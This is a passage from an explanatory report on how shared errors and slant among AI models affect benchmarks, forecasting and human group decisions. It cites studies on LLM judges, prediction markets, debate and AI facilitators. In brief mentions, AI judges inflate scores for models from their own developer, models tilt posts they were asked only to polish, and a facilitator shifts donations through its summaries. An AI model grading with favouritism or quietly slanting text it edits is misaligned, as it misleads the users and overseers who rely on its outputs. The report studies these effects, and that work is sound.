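Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker model gets the same 20 and another 20 wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, the judge marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tested inflated scores in this way, especially for models from its own developer. An AI judge of political slant can likewise miss slant that it shares with the model it grades.

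Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score real résumés in a simulated job market, where each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have been turned down by all 20.

That figure doesn't show that the models treated those applicants unfairly, because the firms were all filling the same kind of job and 20 perfect judges would all have rejected the same 75%. When Kim and colleagues compared hires with their own ratings of the résumés, firms did worst if they all used one model. They did best with the latest model from each of several companies. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but in this case their better accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

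### Hard questions and tempting answers

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because even people who never spoke to each other would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. On a four-option question, one wrong option is often more tempting than the other two. If three-quarters of wrong answers went to that option and the rest were split evenly, two independent judges who both erred would choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM result.

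Questions also differ in difficulty, like the problems in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model. Suppose judges get 10% of easy questions wrong and 70% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each judge is wrong 40% of the time overall, so independent errors would seem to coincide on 16% of questions. In fact, two judges who work separately are both wrong on 25%. If *q* is the chance of error on a question and *q̄* is its average over all questions, the correlation between their errors is

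*r* = Var(*q*) / [*q̄*(1 − *q̄*)]

Here it is 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38, although neither judge influenced the other.

Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, later helped reanalyse the same leaderboards with this problem in mind. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and measured only the agreement that these could not explain. Most of the apparent agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

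This correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model in a test learned the same falsehood, a question about it would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess appeared once they added models from other companies, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

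For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work. The evidence from the Hugging Face models was clearer. Their clusters matched developer and model family better than skill, so some of their similarity must come from how developers built them. The shared-developer effect that Kim and colleagues found also suggests this, since difficult questions are difficult for every company's models.

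It is less clear that models become more alike as they improve. A very accurate model fails mostly on the trickiest questions, which are the most likely to have a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the measured overlap in errors, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error.

When two AI models make the same mistake, the damage to a committee's decision is the same whether the cause is a hard question or shared training text. But if the committee's members would have made that mistake without AI, the AI hasn't made the group worse. To check for this, researchers need to give people and models the same questions.

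A few studies have compared the mistakes of people and AI models. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave people and AI agents 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they succeeded on different questions. Agreement between the human results and each agent's, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.06 to 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. How hard a question is therefore depends on who is answering it, and many people might avoid a mistake that every model makes.

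*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the difficulty of word puzzles was somewhat more correlated between models (0.46 on average) than between models and people (0.28 to 0.42). But it compared models with each other puzzle by puzzle and with people word by word, so the gap may not mean much.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models with people on a task closer to preparing a briefing. Readers and models each picked sentences from the same documents, choosing 14 from a typical document of 70. Two readers had 4.1 of their sentences in common, while two models had 8.7. After a correction for sentence position and length, two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much.

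Models choosing similar sentences for a summary matters for slant by omission, though it isn't correlated error in the strict sense because there is no correct choice. If three councillors had three current models summarise the same report on rubbish collection, the summaries would probably leave out more of the same points than summaries written by three people.

### Ten copies of one model

A group of AI agents often consists of copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a group in a prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price reflects their combined judgment. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B each started with $100, saw the current price and bet on one of two answers to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

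The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using 40 copies didn't help. The copies could see the price and might have followed one another, but the correlation was still about 0.6 when Begin and colleagues ran them separately. The correlation between models from four different families was 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

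Begin and colleagues argue that preference training causes much of this agreement. They tested one form of it, direct preference optimization. Developers of some open models have released versions from just before and just after this step. The second version starts from the first one's weights, so comparing the two isolates the step's effect.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
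|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu results are the most convincing. Princeton's model was barely better than chance before the step, so its errors were close to random and could hardly correlate with other models' errors.

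This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model err together, but the title suggests a broader finding. Begin and colleagues did not test whether preference training also makes different companies' models more alike. Preference training makes a model more consistent, which removes the benefit of asking it repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of error each time it answers any question. Its copies' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and a majority of nine would be right 90% of the time. If training instead makes the model always wrong on 30% of questions and always right on the rest, *r* is 1 and the majority is right only 70% of the time, although a single copy is as accurate as before.

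The choice of questions may also inflate the correlations, since many models will have learned the same misconceptions. Questions that call for rough estimates of quantities avoid both misconceptions and multiple choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to such questions from 15 open models. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the random variation of a single answer around that average.

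About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors was shared. Averaging can only remove the rest, so a team of thirty copies reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies' answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the team would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so even thirty different models would provide less information than two independent ones. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the turning point at around two million, but this pattern explained only a minor part of the agreement. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key and found that mistakes in it were not the main cause, but they could not separate the effects of shared training text from those of misleading questions.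 They had no human answers to the same questions to compare, and their models were fairly small and had no extended reasoning.

### When models average or debate

Averaging across different models reduced error modestly. Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy and got an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams made of copies of just one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

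*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found a larger gain with weights learned from past results. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events listed on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Models may have seen the outcomes of older events in training, so the main comparison used 94 events settled after every model's training data ended. Forecasts were compared by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, a small neural network that weighted the models scored 0.264, and a simpler weighted formula scored 0.241. Both weighted methods beat every individual model.

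However, answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.25. The plain average and all 15 models did worse than that, and the best method did only slightly better, so some of the gain may come from correcting the models' overconfidence rather than from combining the information in their answers. But the neural network picked the right side 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the plain average, so it probably extracted some real information.

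Douven argues that the simpler formula rewarded independence, because it tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48) but not to more accurate models (−0.08). With 15 models, the interval around 0.48 runs from about zero to 0.8, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Models can also discuss a question before they answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat room in groups of three and asked them to reach agreement in short messages. In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar. The agreed estimates had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same three models' first estimates. Discussion also beat averaging when the models reviewed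 scientific papers, tried to spot sabotage by an AI agent and forecast football results.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of three copies of one model on two tasks, and the groups gained nothing in either. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that this is because copies can't correct an error they all share. If three copies overestimate the contents of a jar by about the same amount, none of them can correct the others, but a different model may notice something they missed. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's debates, teams of five copies reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Copies that reconsidered their own answers without debating improved at least as much. A user who saw five agents argue and then agree could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

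Debate between copies of the same model can sometimes help. In Begin and colleagues' study, nine honest copies and one saboteur reached 74% accuracy by debating, compared with 70% for a single copy. Debate between different models may not always help. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested it but drew no conclusion, because a software fault showed some agents the wrong figures.

In three of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' four tasks, the best single model was still more accurate than the mixed group. But Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's was best at reviewing papers, so nobody could have known in advance which one to trust. A mixed group is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, as long as none of its models is much worse than the others.

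### When the size of the group matters

If copies of a model only voted, a larger group would mostly repeat the single model's preference with more certainty. When agents respond to one another, the group can reach a different result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells the agents to reach agreement as a group.

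Flint and colleagues used 11 pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. Each population consisted of copies of one of four models. To study thousands of agents with less computation, they first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated the game from those probabilities.

Interaction between agents strengthened some preferences, created others where a single agent had none, and reversed a few. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand always.

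Chance decides which word gets an early lead in a small group, but these accidents average out in a large one, where a slight tendency in how agents respond to their recent encounters pushes every run in the same direction. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words, though a few large Llama populations never agreed.

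These agents had a reason to match each other and there was no correct answer, so the game is weak evidence of how accurately a group would judge a rubbish contract. But it shows that testing one agent for slant can miss the slant of a group. The direction of the group's slant also varied between models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

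### Do models share a political slant?

Little of this research concerns ideology. The leaderboards test academic and professional knowledge, and the other studies use misconceptions, quantities, forecasts and word games. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes somewhat closer because its subject is cultural. It asked four models 3,000 questions about the features of the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If the models had erred independently and the questions had been equally hard, each model would have had to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many unanimous errors. But obscure scripts are surely harder than familiar ones, so difficulty may again explain some of the shared errors.

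The best evidence is that most models fall on the same side politically. All 41 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested were closer to Democratic voters. *POW* (2025), a study of the range of political views that models will express, describes earlier research in which American models often took progressive positions, while Chinese models differed between their domestic and international versions.

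Models that lean the same way politically do not necessarily make the same errors, just as two people who both vote Democratic can disagree about half the items in a city budget. Models also differ greatly in how one-sidedly they write, as the gap between OpenAI's and Google's models in *The Washington Post*'s test showed. A stricter test would compare models issue by issue, subtract the agreement that a shared left lean would produce, and check the result against that for pairs of people from the same party.

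Even a single model's position can vary. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues in several ways. The model's stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, and changing the question's language had the largest effect. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that models from the same family did not reliably share a slant. For example, OpenAI's models generally leaned left and libertarian in English, but GPT-3.5 moved toward the authoritarian right in Urdu.

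Two councillors who put the rubbish question to the same chatbot in different words may therefore get answers with different emphases, and the errors in those answers would correlate less than if the wording had been identical. But if most models lean the same way on an issue, switching to another company's chatbot may change the details of the advice without changing its slant.

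## Do groups of humans and AI judge better or worse?

Adding AI to a group of people often improves the group's judgment. The combination has beaten both people alone and AI alone mainly when a computer pooled answers that people and models had given separately. Results are less consistent when people talk with an AI or read its advice before they decide. No published experiment appears to have measured the decisions of a group that included a deliberately slanted AI.

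### People and models on the same headlines

If people avoid the mistakes that models share, a mixed group can correct errors that a group of models can't. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with news headlines about men and women, young and old people, or white and Black Americans. Half were genuine. In the other half, researchers had swapped the groups, so a headline reporting that men were more likely than women to feel better off now reported that women were more likely to. Eighteen models rated how likely each headline was to be genuine, and Abels and Lenaerts compared these with people's ratings from an earlier experiment.

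All 18 models were more accurate than the average person, who was right 55% of the time. The best, GPT-4o, was right 72% of the time, though it may have seen some of the genuine headlines in training. But the models tended to be wrong about the same headlines. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with the Q-statistic:

*Q* = (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ − *N*₁₀*N*₀₁) / (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ + *N*₁₀*N*₀₁)

For any two judges, *N*₁₁ is the number of headlines both get right, *N*₀₀ the number both get wrong, *N*₁₀ the number only the first gets right, and *N*₀₁ the number only the second gets right. *Q* is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if one of them is never right when the other is wrong. *Q* averaged 0.855 among models, 0.387 among people and 0.548 in mixed crowds.

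These *Q* values are higher than the corresponding values of *r*, the correlation used in the effective-number formula. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time. If they were independent, the second would be wrong on 40% of the headlines that the first got wrong. With the people's *Q*, the second would be wrong on about 52% of them, and with the models' *Q*, about 73%. This makes *r* roughly 0.20 for the people and 0.56 for the models. Eight such people would therefore be equivalent to 3.4 independent judges, and eight such models to only 1.6.

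Averaging several models' ratings did not remove their biases. On a scale from 0 to 100, individual models rated genuine good news about white people an average of 24 points more believable than genuine good news about Black people, and the averaged ratings had the same gap. The bias of an average is just the average of the biases, although Abels and Lenaerts write that averaging can make biases worse. On altered headlines, the typical gender bias was 11 points in favour of women, both for individual models and for their average. It was statistically significant in only a minority of models but clear in the average, because averaging removed the random variation that hid it.

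Crowds did much better when some members were given more weight than others. Abels and Lenaerts first gave each member one fixed weight, then used ExpertiseTrees, a method that can give a member different weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. The method adds a separate set of weights for a topic only if that improves the crowd's results. The table shows the accuracy of crowds of eight.

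| Crowd | Plain average | Fixed weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| People and models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Best models on a standard benchmark | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and those best models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

With a plain average, adding people to randomly chosen models slightly reduced accuracy. Weighting by topic did not improve those models' accuracy but raised the people's by almost eight points, because people differ in which topics they judge well. This gain also shows that the people's low *Q* didn't come only from guesswork, which would have lowered the correlation without adding any information. In the best mixed crowd, the gap on ethnicity fell from 24 points to 4.

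The weights have to be fitted on questions with known answers. Abels and Lenaerts fitted them on some of the headlines and tested them on others. A budget committee would need a record of what each councillor and chatbot had predicted about earlier contracts, and how much those contracts saved. Few committees keep such a record, and none could exist for questions of value.

### Pooling diagnoses and sharing them

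*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale in medicine. It combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five models, covering 2,133 written cases. Diagnoses earned more points for ranking higher on a list and for coming from a source that had been more reliable on other cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model's accuracy, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician.

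Physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in about a third of those cases.

This may work less well for a committee that votes yes or no. Medicine has tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other while correct ones match. In a yes-or-no vote on a contract, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The cases also came from a teaching platform, whose editors may have left out very difficult or rare cases and included too few common, straightforward ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains they found as an upper limit for real practice.

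The physicians in that study never saw the models' answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two for the clinician. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians gained almost nothing from a model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

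In both trials, the person had the final say and the pair did no better than the AI. A physician can ignore good advice that a scoring rule would always count. Asking more AIs also has limited value. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 348 people, advice from a small panel of AIs improved accuracy over advice from one, but larger panels brought no further improvement.

### Have forecasters copied AI's errors?

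*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors over several years in the community on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and Spiro concludes that they are practically a single forecaster.

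A high correlation between forecasters' errors doesn't show that they share a bias. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, as in the Brier score. Two forecasters who always answer "about 50%" are both about 0.5 too low when an event happens and about 0.5 too high when it doesn't, so their errors correlate at almost 1 even though they share no bias.

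Better forecasters' errors can also be correlated without any shared mistakes. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't. Their forecasts vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes contribute 0.35² = 0.1225 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the independent variation adds 0.2² = 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.1225/0.1625, or 0.75, and each has a Brier score of 0.16. Spiro's models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, so models with no shared mistakes could produce roughly the correlation of 0.77.

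The effective-number formula is also wrong here. It would count nine of these imaginary forecasters as equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Yet each gives the right outcome a probability above 50% about 77% of the time, and a majority of the nine would do so 97% of the time.

Real models probably share some errors. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models' estimates of quantities shared errors that this kind of hedging didn't explain. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, then do the same for pairs of people answering the same questions. Spiro's comparison figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research.

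The second study examined whether the Metaculus community moved toward the models after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Spiro took 179 questions that were open before and after the launch and compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community did move in the models' direction (*r* = 0.20). But the models' forecasts often pointed toward the true outcome, and a community that learns from the news will move that way as well. Spiro therefore used a regression to separate the two:

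community's shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The coefficient for the models, β₂, was 0.023 (*p* = 0.36). If the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's old one, the community moved an extra 0.23 points toward it (95% interval −0.27 to 0.73). By comparison, the community moved only 0.61 points for every 10 that separated its forecast from the actual outcome, so the data allow that it could have moved about as strongly toward the models' forecast as toward the outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

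It also relied on forecasts generated in 2025. A forecaster who consulted ChatGPT in January 2023 was using a much weaker model that may have given a different answer. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to AI, since their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), about half that of the best model. The result is weak evidence about people who know less about a subject than the chatbot does.

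In the third study, Spiro calculated how much the models and the community each overestimated the likelihood of events in five categories, such as technology and health. The correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.87 on questions settled before ChatGPT to −0.28 on those settled afterwards, whereas it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro infers that models learned existing human biases from their training text.

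Five points are too few to support much of this. The interval around 0.87 runs from just below zero to 0.99, the change was not significant (*p* = 0.92), and the later figures for health and technology are based on six and eight questions. The early resemblance may also come partly from the questions themselves. Spiro lists one model bias per category for both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions date from before ChatGPT. If unexpectedly few technology events happened in those years, both people and models would look too optimistic about technology, regardless of what the models had learned.

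### An AI that runs the discussion

An AI can help a group without giving it any answers. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each participant knew some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had, and each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups often fail at such tasks because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

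In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't steer anyone toward the answer. Of the groups without GPT-5, 15 of 46 (33%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it messaged members privately.

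Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members picked the right candidate, so a two-to-one majority for the right person counted as a failure. The AI also made groups far more likely to vote unanimously, which could account for part of the improvement. Groups that received public messages did share more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups that received private messages shared 1.9, which was not significantly more than without AI, yet just as many of them succeeded as with public messages.

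The seven councillors resemble these groups in that one member, who once ran a depot, knows things the others don't. An AI adds independent information to the decision if it gets that member to speak, but if all seven consult a chatbot beforehand, they each bring the same information from it.

A conversation with an AI before the meeting can also be designed to be neutral. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Some first spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasons and assumptions without arguing for a side. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, on an index of quality that rewards things like justified claims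 and respect for counterarguments.

The scores came from Gemma 4, which had also held the conversations, so they may be biased towards the style it had encouraged, although a check against human ratings found good agreement. People who had talked with the AI changed their views before the group discussion, while the others changed theirs during it. This timing matters more for slant, because a slanted AI used in the same way could sway members before they had heard one another.

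### AI-written group statements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes a small group's conclusions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice count of these predicted rankings selects the statements that members see. The members then vote, criticise the winner and receive a revised version.

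More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments, including a group chosen to reflect the British population. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement within groups fell after AI-mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones.

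None of this measures accuracy, since the questions had no right answers and people can agree on a worse policy. It is also hard to tell who moved toward whom. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average, so the minority in a particular group is not guaranteed influence.

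On some topics, groups that never met also shifted in the same direction. Good arguments could cause this, because most groups will think of the same ones. A slant in the AI that wrote all their statements could cause it too. Comparing these shifts with those of groups with human mediators would help to distinguish the two causes.

The vote offers limited protection against slant, since members can choose only among statements that the AI has written. If every draft about rubbish collection opens with savings, the winner will too, even if the count is fair. Members can object during the round of criticism, but only if someone notices what is missing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from the researcher Palomo Hernández, that the training data, the goal of the system and the method of counting all contain choices about what deliberation is for.

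### Who moves toward whom

When several AI agents join a group, they can have disproportionate influence because they are similar to one another. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants wrote a description and then saw one from a randomly assigned partner, without knowing whether that partner was human. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common description.

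| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | People |
| 50% | 15% lower | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

The agents began with similar descriptions because they were copies of one model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. Anyone who met several agents therefore heard much the same description each time. When agents made up one-third of the participants, they already supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. People at first resisted descriptions from partners they thought were AI, but gradually adopted them as they became common.

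When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick to their own wording, the group's descriptions became less alike, but the agents had about twice as much influence on the ideas in them, relative to their influence on the words. A model with a fixed slant might affect a committee in a similar way. The finding that a few agents adapt to people is weak, because nobody has strong convictions about an abstract shape and only three agents took part in the condition with the lowest share of agents.

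Participants in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) revised their policy preferences more after a direct discussion than after AI agents deliberated for them.

### What happens if the AI is slanted

The closest evidence on slant in group decisions comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI that nobody had told to take a side. In the study, 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities. In the larger of two experiments, each group held one discussion without AI and two facilitated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under different instructions. The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high.

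The facilitator did change where some of the money went. The share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one version and 3.8 points lower with the other. In a city budget of $10 million, 5.5 points would be $550,000.

Transcripts suggest that the AI did this by summarising. When it repeated one member's unusual proposal, the others gave that proposal more weight as a starting point. This mechanism is different from political slant, and a left-leaning model would be unlikely to move money away from a women's charity. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But participants preferred the discussions with AI and found them more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal than before. A group may therefore not suspect that an AI is influencing its decision.

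In another experiment, reported in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), 894 people discussed tasks and political motions with an AI facilitator instructed to stay neutral. Their views moved toward the motions by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The paper warns that someone could misuse such facilitators to steer a group.

Theory suggests that an AI's small slants can add up when people communicate through it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. When Grok explained posts about abortion on X, it also supplied supporting context more often for anti-abortion posts, because of one guideline in its instructions.

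Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a network in which people see only the AI's versions of one another's opinions. At each step, a person's new opinion is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × average of *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here λ is how firmly people hold to their original opinion, and *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν is the AI's edit, which pulls each opinion toward a point ν. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), with λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.95 and ν = 0.8. One edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.515. People then adjust to the edited opinions and the AI edits the results, and this repeats until the network settles at 0.55, more than three times as far from the starting point as after one edit. This calculation describes imaginary people, and simulations on real network data have the same limitation. In a committee that meets face to face, members would also hear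 one another's unedited opinions.

Other experiments include a one-sided AI but no group of people. Fisher and colleagues measured how a slanted model changed individuals' budgets. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had three agents agree or disagree with one person and tracked that person's opinion. Jury research is even less relevant here. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used AI to simulate the jurors and left out their deliberation.

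The missing experiment would randomly assign groups to a slanted or a balanced AI, let them deliberate, and compare their decisions, ideally including some on questions with known answers. To detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which Velez and colleagues found for one openly persuasive conversation, researchers would need about 120 people per condition, or 40 groups of three. To detect 0.14, which Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's own lean, they would need about 800 people per condition, or 270 groups. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice because discussion makes the members of a group more alike.

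## What happens when AI-influenced opinions become training data?

When people repeat what an AI told them, later models may learn from their words as if they were independent opinions. In theory, this loop can leave a whole population with the same slanted view. AI-written text already makes up a large part of the web, and people have picked up some of the words that AI uses unusually often. But no study has traced a political opinion from a model to people and into the next model.

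### Averaging beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled the loop mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They started from the DeGroot model, in which people estimate an unknown number and repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of the estimates around them. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the estimates normally converge on one value, called the consensus.

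They then added an AI that averages the population's beliefs. It gives each person a training weight, which might be larger for people who write more online. People give the AI's output some weight alongside their neighbours' views, and the AI retrains on the beliefs that result:

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) × Σ αⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

Here *a* is the AI's output, *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief, αⱼ is person *j*'s training weight and *T*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* listens to person *j*. Reliance, βᵢ, is the weight person *i* gives the AI. Persistence, ρ, is the weight the AI's old output keeps when the AI retrains, so a low ρ means fast retraining.

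The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the simple average of everyone's initial estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues use that average as the benchmark because they assume each person starts with an independent, unbiased and equally good estimate. An AI improves learning if it narrows the gap.

### A small case

Suppose half of a city's residents think a private rubbish contractor would save $0.8 million a year and the other half think $0.4 million. Everyone gives all opinions equal weight, so without an AI they would settle on the fair consensus of $0.6 million after one round, and the learning gap would be zero.

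Now add an AI that takes 80% of its training weight from the first group, perhaps because its members publish four times as much. The AI's first output is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, while the residents, who have so far heard only one another, are at 0.60. With reliance at 0.3 and persistence at 0.7, the residents then move up to 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.636, and the AI moves down to 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.684. They keep approaching each other and meet at

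[β × 0.72 + (1 − ρ) × 0.60] / (β + 1 − ρ) = 0.66

If reliance doubles to 0.6, they settle at 0.68. No evidence supports the extra $60,000 or $80,000, but nobody would dispute it because the residents and the AI all agree.

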